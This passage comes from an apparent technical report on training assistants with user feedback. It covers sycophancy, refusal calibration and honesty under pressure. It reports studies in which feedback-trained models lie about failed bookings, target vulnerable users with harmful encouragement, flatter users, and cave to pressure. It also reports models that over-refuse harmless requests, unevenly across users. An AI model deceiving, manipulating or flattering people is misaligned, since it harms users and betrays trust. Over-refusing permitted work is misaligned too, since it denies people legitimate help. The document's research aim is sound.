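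OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also thinks the user ratings probably increased sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers.

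Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small, randomly chosen group of users gets the new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' favourable reactions than to the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

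On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B test results are good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to add tests for sycophancy.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Still, the episode shows that feedback from a huge and varied population offers little protection against a bias that most people share. If users in every country like being agreed with, collecting ratings from more countries won't remove that bias.

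### What hearts and thumbs reward

Han and colleagues measured this kind of effect in Meta's assistant. They trained a reward model to predict Love reactions, then trained versions of the assistant with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the predicted Love score no weight, a small weight or a larger weight. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the small weight increased Love reactions by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%.

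The assistant became more cheerful, especially in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of the original assistant's messages and in 2.8% of those from the version with the larger weight, which sometimes repeated it turn after turn to a user who wasn't leaving. The assistant had learned to say goodbye because users often give a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly.

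The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised proper refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples that caused the second problem, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward instead. But the model predicted users' reactions very well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live tests. Accurate predictions of what users will like can therefore be a poor guide to what will serve them.

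A second Meta team found similar problems in chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of these chatbots and concludes that predicted user reactions are unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the useful clarifying question that came before it, which teaches the model to favour long answers over questions. Thumbs-up ratings at the end of a conversation reward flattery. The balance of positive and negative ratings varies between uses such as romantic role-play and making images, so the reward model can predict a rating from the kind of conversation without assessing the answer. It also gives too much weight to how pleased the user already seemed.

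### Learning whom to manipulate

These averages can hide what happens to small groups. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which predates the GPT-4o episode, a model learned to target the 2% of users who were vulnerable. The researchers took Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs.

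In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told the assistant about a temptation such as drug use. When every user rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to encourage all of them. When only 2% did, it picked them out from hints that they were gullible or too dependent on it.

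On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model that had learned to target the 2% scored the same as it had before training. An A/B test could miss the change too. Suppose that 98% of users approve of 50% of the answers both before and after the change, while the other 2% go from approving of 50% to approving of 90%. Overall approval would rise from 50% to 50.8%, which would look to the developer like a small improvement.

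The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding conventional safety data, even as three quarters of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour towards these users, though it improved the benchmark scores. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. With this filtering, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

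The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows what training can do with such feedback, not how often real users give it. They argue that a small minority of such users would be enough to produce harmful behavior. The later work at Meta confirms that real reactions can teach an assistant to please its users at the expense of helping them, especially in emotional conversations. But Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation, not by how vulnerable the users were, so their test could not have revealed whether the assistant targeted vulnerable users.

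### Safer ways to use the feedback

Nie and colleagues kept user reactions in their process but gave them less influence. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers in real conversations. The researchers used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help choose among finished answers for fine-tuning. To keep popular characters from dominating the data, they limited each character to 3% of the conversations.

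The team also learned to distrust large improvements. Their twelfth version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on public conversations, but in only 43.7% according to one trained on conversations with staff and contractors. In live use, an index of the time and effort people put into their chats fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a wide gap between the two reward models as a warning, and aims for a win rate of about 60%. These safeguards protect engagement, which was the product's goal, but wouldn't necessarily protect honesty.

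Live data also goes out of date. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in the next three batches only 56% to 58% of the time when they judged finished conversations, and 50% to 51% when they chatted with the character themselves. Guessing would give 50%. Training on each new batch restored much of the accuracy. Both the requests and the answers had changed between batches, so developers shouldn't expect one early set of interaction data to stay useful.

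Real use was most clearly valuable for finding failures the developer had overlooked. Nie and colleagues discovered that their chatbot often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, and that their reward model also scored English replies higher. They collected the failed conversations, wrote corrected examples and bought extra comparisons for Hindi. On a set of difficult cases, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

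## Training refusal calibration

Users also complain about proper refusals, and Peng and colleagues had to correct 572 such complaints. Developers therefore train refusals mostly from written policies and prepared requests. These can teach an assistant what to refuse, but how strict it should be also depends on who its users are.

### Two error rates

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that an assistant refuses, and the missed-refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it answers.

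Suppose a developer tests two assistants on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. The first refuses 475 of the harmful ones and 25 of the harmless ones. The second refuses 250 of each, as if it were tossing a coin. Both have a refusal rate of 50%, but the first makes 50 mistakes and the second makes 500. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, m the missed-refusal rate and o the over-refusal rate, then

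refusal rate = h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × o

Many combinations of m and o give the same total. A more informative summary is Youden's J, which subtracts the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones:

J = (1 − m) − o

It is 0.90 for the first assistant and 0 for the second.

J does not depend on how common harmful requests are. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, and an assistant refuses 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, for a J of 0.94. Out of a million requests, it would rightly refuse 950 and wrongly refuse 9,990, more than ten wrong refusals for every right one. Right refusals would outnumber wrong ones only if the assistant refused fewer than about 1 in 1,050 harmless requests.

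The balance changes with the users, even if the assistant stays the same. The shares in this table are invented for illustration.

| Service | Harmful requests | Right refusals per million requests | Wrong refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tutor for schools | 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | about 10,000 |
| General assistant | 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 |
| Anonymous service that attracts misuse | 1 in 20 | 47,500 | 9,500 |

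Suppose the developer makes the assistant stricter, which cuts missed refusals from 5% to 1% but raises over-refusals from 1% to 3%. The general assistant then makes about 500 extra wrong refusals for each harmful answer prevented, while the anonymous service makes fewer than ten. Frustrating 500 users may be acceptable to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent an insulting limerick.

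The developer therefore needs to estimate how common each kind of harmful request is. Even records of real use give only a rough answer for rare requests. If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten.

### Training from a written policy

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes two earlier OpenAI methods that, like constitutional training, start from a written text. Rule-based rewards split a safety policy into clauses and score answers against them. A refusal might gain points for withholding dangerous instructions and lose some for lecturing the user. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, teaches a model to reason about the policy before it answers.

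These models still learned to either help fully or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. That made them sensitive to wording. In one example, o3 refused a blunt request but fully answered a more technically worded request for the same information.

In August 2025, OpenAI described safe completion, a method it had used to train GPT-5. It judges whether the answer is safe, whereas the method it replaced judged whether the request looked malicious. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour around whether an answer would make harm materially easier. The assistant can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, but not with usable instructions. It should still refuse if users say they intend to hurt someone, even if they ask only for general information.

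Training has four steps:

1. The developer assigns each request to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour. Each category has a written specification of which answers are safe.
2. A reasoning model receives the request and the specification. It works through the specification and then answers fully, gives only general information, or refuses with a reason and safer alternatives.
3. Another model discards examples with unsafe answers. The developer removes the specification from the remaining prompts and fine-tunes the assistant on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The assistant thus learns to apply the policy without having it in front of it.
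4. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes new answers. One reward model scores their safety and another their helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose detailed instructions for stealing a car score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, so their reward, the product of the two, is 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.10. An overview that helps owners protect their cars might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.70. The assistant therefore gains little by replacing dangerous help with a bare refusal, and much more by replacing it with safe, useful help.

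OpenAI tested the method with two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain occurs because a bare refusal gets the lowest score.

People who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared the two models' answers to 2,000 real requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons, the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, and the two tied in the rest.

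The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning version posed moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

None of the four steps requires users' complaints or ratings. Judging answers by their content should also make the assistant rely less on guesses about the person asking, but OpenAI didn't report results by user group.

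### Practising on matched requests

Training a model to follow a refusal policy also requires example requests. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) generated these in pairs. For the training set, they took 2,000 harmful English requests and used a model to replace the words that made each one harmful with a gap, translate the resulting template, and fill the gap in different ways. For example, the gap in "How do I hide ___ from my wife?" could be filled with "a stolen gun" or "a birthday present". Because the two versions otherwise share their wording, a model trained on them can't learn to refuse based on the sentence pattern alone.

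The researchers fine-tuned four small assistants on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages, then applied DPO. They collected no data from users. The table shows the results in 60 languages on requests built from a separate source.

| Assistant | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% |
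| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% |

The same method reduced both errors in the Apertus models but made Olmo refuse seven times as many harmless requests. A developer therefore has to measure both error rates again for each model. The training also weakened other abilities, with Llama's score on a test of school mathematics falling from 84.0% to 68.5%.

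Safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it contained, which is encouraging for developers who can't cover every language. Fluent speakers with safety expertise checked examples in 11 languages and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the refusals in the last column were probably correct.

### How well calibration transfers

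Developers check whether a model has learned more than a list of alarming words by testing it on harmless requests that sound dangerous. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) traces the history of these tests. XSTest, the first dedicated to over-refusal, has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. OR-Bench followed with 80,000 prompts, and across the 32 models tested on it, stronger safety tended to come with more over-refusal.

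Both tests have lost some of their value. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models score close to the best possible on the classic tests. Neuwinger and colleagues used a model as a judge, and it labelled about 20% of OR-Bench's prompts harmful, so a perfect assistant would refuse some of them.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. *Door-in-the-Face* counted them in two ways, by searching answers for refusal phrases and by having a judge assess the answers. For GPT-5 mini, the phrase search gave a refusal rate of 32.8% and the judge gave 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal and then helped anyway. For Claude Opus 5, the phrase search gave 7.0% and the judge gave 11.5%, because the model refused in a more conversational way.

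RefusalBench tests whether calibration holds up in a specialist field. It has 141 requests for help with protein research, in 47 sets of three that share a task and differ only in the protein and its risk. The harmless version concerns a human protein with no known security risk, the borderline version a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a toxin or one of the most tightly controlled organisms. The researchers put each request to each of 19 models five times. They also wrote 15 clearly dangerous requests that every model should refuse.

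Overall refusal rates on the 141 requests ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The table shows selected models, with J calculated from the harmless and dual-use requests.

| Model | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | Clearly dangerous refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
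| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.00 |

Kimi refused the most but barely distinguished between harmless and dual-use requests. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both refused every dangerous request, but Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless ones.

Gemini's low score is harder to interpret. The dual-use requests come with a legitimate research purpose, so it isn't obvious that an assistant should refuse them. If J is calculated with the clearly dangerous requests instead, Gemini's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92. Gemini also gave partial, hedged help with 64% of the dual-use requests. These responses might be good safe completions or might give away too much, and J doesn't measure which. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a similar division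 between developers who refuse biology requests whenever in doubt and those who refuse very little.

### Refusals that come from a filter

The refusal rate customers experience doesn't always reflect what the model learned, because many services also run a separate filter that can block a request before the model answers. Weidener and colleagues suspect that such a filter explains many of the Claude refusals, 99.8% of which gave the same type of reason. *Evaluating calibrated refusal* (2026) found that filters triggered most refusals of biology tasks before the model began to reason. On a difficult subset of OR-Bench, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that a filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model could therefore remove only about a quarter of those refusals.

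This may explain why developers and customers report different results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which describes their safety tests, reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both results can be true because they cover different subjects and Vals AI tested the whole service.

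Anthropic reports fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than Fable 5 had at launch. It kept a wide safety margin because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, and expects its filters to keep blocking some harmless uses. The trade-off between stopping harmful requests and allowing harmless ones can also appear in a model's own behaviour. In cybersecurity tests of its coding assistant, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

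### Refusals that depend on the user

An average over-refusal rate can hide large differences between users. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, MIT, 2024) tested three models on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Each question came either after a short biography of an invented user or with no biography.

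| User description | Refused by Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
| Highly educated American | 3.3% |
| Less educated American | 3.0% |
| Highly educated foreigner | 3.8% |
| Less educated foreigner | 10.9% |

Neither trait alone raised the refusal rate much, so testing them one at a time would have missed the problem. When "Alexei", from a small Russian village, asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that this had nothing to do with fishing, cars or folk music and suggested returning to those subjects. Claude answered such questions correctly for other users, so it could have answered this one. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such increase in refusals.

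The biographies were caricatures, few people introduce themselves this way, and all three models are old. But many assistants now store what users tell them, so a similar description could affect an answer long after the user gave it.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested newer models by asking them to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Qwen3-VL 8B never refused, but Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said "I'm Black" than when the user said "I'm White". Instructions in African American English did not produce such a gap.

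Haq and Saldías attribute the gap to safety training that reacts to explicit mentions of identity. But almost 98% of the failures they counted as refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, so Gemma may often have misunderstood the task. Out of roughly 2,200 requests for each description, Gemma evaded 630 from users who called themselves Black, and 848 from the White and Singaporean users combined. It evaded only 95 of the standard-English requests without a description. Much of the effect therefore came from including any description, though that doesn't explain why the effect was largest for Black users.

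Mentioning a group in the request can have a similar effect. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. People who ask about their own community are likely to get these refusals more often, even if the assistant doesn't know who they are.

Differences between languages follow no single pattern:

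- GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about social groups in English and none in Swahili, according to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Gemini refused none in either language.
- On medical questions, *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-4o refused nothing in English but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash refused almost nothing in any of the nine languages tested.
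- For harmful requests, *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found that four open models refused far less often in Somali than in English.
- Neuwinger and colleagues found the opposite for Llama 3.3 70B, which answered more harmful requests in English than in translation.

*PowerBench* (2026), which tested requests for help in gaining or shifting power, also found that each model favours different languages. A developer can't assume that speakers of less common languages get more refusals, or fewer, without testing the particular model.

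### Missing data, wrong policy or wrong inference

These gaps could arise because the model had too few examples, because its policy or filter is too strict, or because it drew a wrong conclusion about the user.

Missing data is the most plausible cause of the differences between languages, though closing the gap may take less data than its size suggests. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined models' internal activity in 23 languages. In most of these languages, the activity differed clearly between harmful and harmless requests, even where the models failed to refuse the harmful ones. The models had learned the distinction in these languages but hadn't learned to act on it in all of them. That fits the finding that training on matched pairs also helped in languages outside the training set.

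The gap in the data may be in raters' judgments rather than users' requests. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language and often scored such texts lower than equivalents in mainstream white English. It identifies unrepresentative preference data as a possible source of this bias. A developer who trains refusals with one of these reward models could pass the bias on to the assistant, even if the written policy is fair.

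A wrong policy better explains the refusals of harmless protein research. RefusalBench didn't say who the users were, and the Claude models' refusal rates for tasks on ordinary human proteins ranged from 10% for predicting a protein's structure to 84% for designing an enzyme. More examples of different users wouldn't change a rule that treats the task itself as suspicious. Complaints from biologists could show the developer how the rule hinders their work, but someone would still have to decide whether to relax it.

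Claude 3 Opus seems to have drawn a wrong inference about Alexei, since it answered the same question without the biography. A stated workplace can cause the same error. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added a supreme-court context to prompts from OR-Bench. With that context, Llama 3.1 8B refused 59% of German prompts about sexual content, up from 6%, although people who work in a court have good reason to ask about such things.

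A developer can correct wrong inferences without finding real users like Alexei. They can include the same harmless question in the training data with and without a description of the user, and require equally useful answers to both. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a related experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to treat paired texts in two dialects alike. Refusals fell from 42% to 5.5% for African American English and from 39% to 2.9% for standard English. The gap narrowed only from 3 points to 2.6, so the training mostly made the model refuse less for both dialects.

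The model should learn to take some of what users say about themselves into account. Someone who asks about medicine doses and says they are 12 needs a different answer than a nurse does, and a stated plan to hurt a neighbour is a reason to refuse. The policy has to specify which facts about a user may change an answer, and the training pairs should include examples in which they do.

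## Training honesty under pressure

Some of what users say about themselves or about an assistant's answer should change that answer. For example, an assistant that has advised against antibiotics for a cold should keep to that advice if the user merely insists, but change it if the user adds that a doctor has just found a bacterial infection. An assistant can also be sycophantic when nobody has objected, such as by praising a user as an attentive father when he mentions giving his children leftover antibiotics for every cold.

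A developer therefore has to train the assistant to resist insistence and avoid flattery without also training it to ignore evidence.

### Telling insistence from evidence

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured resistance to pressure and response to evidence separately:

yielding rate = right answers abandoned under pressure / all right first answers

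updating rate = wrong answers corrected after evidence / all wrong first answers

A scripted user applied pressure by suggesting a wrong answer and asking whether the model was sure. The script supplied evidence by giving the model a reference note. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones. Qwen3 8B abandoned 17.1% and corrected 53.7%. A model that never changed its answer would score 0% on both rates, because it would never give up a right answer or correct a wrong one. Such a model would have looked ideal in most earlier studies, which usually reported only how often models abandoned right answers.

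Leading models also differ in how readily they change their answers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions along with a claim about the answer, and varied the claim's source. In half the cases, the claim was right and the model's original answer was wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the claim 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead, but it also seldom changed its answer when it had good reason to.

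Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models agree with users to win their approval. They told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, but the models still followed users' false claims about as often as before. The researchers conclude that models treat any claim in a conversation as evidence and give unsupported claims too much weight. This would explain why instructions to resist users' opinions also made the models less responsive to reliable sources, which the instructions didn't mention.

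Even an objection without evidence can be useful if it makes the assistant check its work. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, y the share of those that the assistant abandons after an objection, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × y

Suppose that an assistant, when it reconsiders, abandons 10% of its right answers (y) and corrects 40% of its wrong ones (c). If 70% of its answers were right at first, its accuracy rises by 5 percentage points. If 95% were right, its accuracy falls by 7.5 points. The same tendency to reconsider can therefore raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones.

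How much an assistant can write before answering also affects how it responds to pressure. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model cannot finish reasoning before it answers, measures that suppress giving in to pressure also suppress self-correction. When the model has enough room to reason, the two behaviours separate and self-correction becomes the larger effect. A test that allows only a one-word reply could therefore make an assistant look more sycophantic than it is in use.

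### Why ratings can reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether human ratings are a cause of sycophancy. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all were sycophantic. When a user doubted a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on an argument or poem if the user claimed to like it or to have written it.

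The researchers then had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early preference data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or less assertive. They used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points, and the raters also favoured truthful answers.

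A further experiment tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. A developer who offers raters only a curt correction and a well-written falsehood may therefore train the reward model to favour the falsehood.

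Crowdworkers also preferred the corrections that came with explanations overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's claim and couldn't look anything up, so persuasive writing probably caused more of their mistakes than flattery did. Ratings weren't the only cause of sycophancy, because Claude 2 already showed some before its reinforcement learning began.

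Newer evidence suggests the bias varies greatly between datasets. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta had a model grade how strongly answers in three datasets agreed with the user (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Preference data | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
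|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared when users were right, so it wasn't necessarily a preference for flattery. In Chatbot Arena, however, the preference was especially strong when users made invalid moral claims, such as poor justifications for how they had treated someone.

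Community Alignment's raters came from five countries, but nobody can tell from this comparison how much their variety helped, because the prompts, instructions and candidate answers also differed between datasets. Community Alignment's candidate answers came from a single model, and 69.8% of the pairs were equally agreeable, compared with 39.6% in Anthropic's data. These ties explain only part of the difference in results. Among pairs that did differ in agreeableness, the more agreeable answer won about 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in each of the other datasets.

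Replacing raters with a model can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B separately on each set of rules. On average, the resulting models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rules favouring the opposite values. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Still, a developer whose constitution includes kindness should check whether the grading model will rate an answer as kind when it contradicts the user.

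### What agreement does to people

People may rate an agreeable answer highly even when it makes them behave worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do with how often people did.

One set of cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, so the human endorsement rate was 0% by design. The models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of these posts. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about harmful behaviour, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

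Cheng and colleagues report that, across these cases and a set of general advice questions, models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, because the figures for the three sets (48, 51 and 47) average 49.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic model felt 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

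Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality across the three experiments. In the live conversations, they also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the model that made people less likely to apologise. OpenAI had a similar problem when users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

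The effects persisted when the researchers accounted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, so recruiting a more varied group of American raters would probably not remove the bias. The experiments can't show whether people in other cultures react the same way. They also lacked a neutral condition. The comparison model disapproved of participants' actions, so some of the difference may be due to criticism rather than flattery.

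### Anthropic's guidance study

Anthropic's study of personal guidance, published in April 2026, examined the problem in real conversations, addressed it in training, and then returned to real conversations. The researchers sampled 1 million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. A classifier picked out 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

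Another classifier judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed that a partner was at fault after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

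Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations in total, about a third of those the study found. A developer who had only written test questions might have discovered that relationships were a weak spot, as Cheng and colleagues did with Reddit posts. But the developer would have needed records of real use to learn how common the problem was and how it compared with failures on other subjects.

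The records were also useful for choosing what to practise. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But the extra pushback explains little of the higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. If pushback raises the rate from 9% to 18%, an increase in pushback from 15% to 21% of conversations adds only about half a percentage point. One-sided accounts are another plausible cause, since Claude can't ask the absent partner what happened.

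The researchers identified how users pushed back in real conversations that drew out sycophancy. For example, some criticised Claude's first assessment, and others gave a lot of one-sided detail. The researchers built synthetic relationship scenarios from these patterns. The model in training wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution.

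For the test, Anthropic used real conversations that people had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It asked the new model to continue part of each conversation as if the model had written Claude's earlier replies itself, a technique called prefilling. This is harder than starting a new conversation because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already said. Anthropic has used the same technique to test whether its models can change course in troubling conversations about suicide and self-harm.

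In this test, Opus 4.7 halved its predecessor's rate on relationship guidance and improved across guidance as a whole. Claude Mythos Preview, another new model, also improved. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. The older Sonnet 4.6 kept changing its verdict when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

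The improvement on other subjects is encouraging, because the synthetic scenarios covered only relationships. But the researchers say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because they had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the scenarios. The test may also favour newer models slightly, because it consists of conversations in which older models had already failed. The rate halved in these difficult conversations, but it may have changed by more or less in ordinary use.

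The study provides little information about who was affected. Anthropic published its results by subject, not by users' country or background. Claude's users aren't representative of the public, and those who share conversations through a feedback button may not be representative of Claude's users. The classifiers were themselves Claude models, though the researchers checked a small number of their labels by hand.

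### Training without user logs

Developers can also create training examples from questions with known answers. An early example is *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind. They turned 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as whether a film review was positive. A program then added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with the claim at random. Because the user's opinion was unrelated to the right answer, a model could learn to disregard it.

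The researchers removed from the training data any claims that a model had judged wrongly before seeing a user's opinion. To a model that can't tell whether a claim is true, the correct answers in the examples seem to agree with users at random. One 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically when trained without this filter, but when trained with it, the model judged simple sums almost perfectly even when the user endorsed an absurd answer.

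The training data contained no arithmetic, so this was transfer to a new subject. The models also became 4.7% to 10.0% less likely to repeat a user's view on questions with no correct answer, such as political ones. But the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began to agree with every false sum the user endorsed. It may have lacked the knowledge to tell true claims from false ones.

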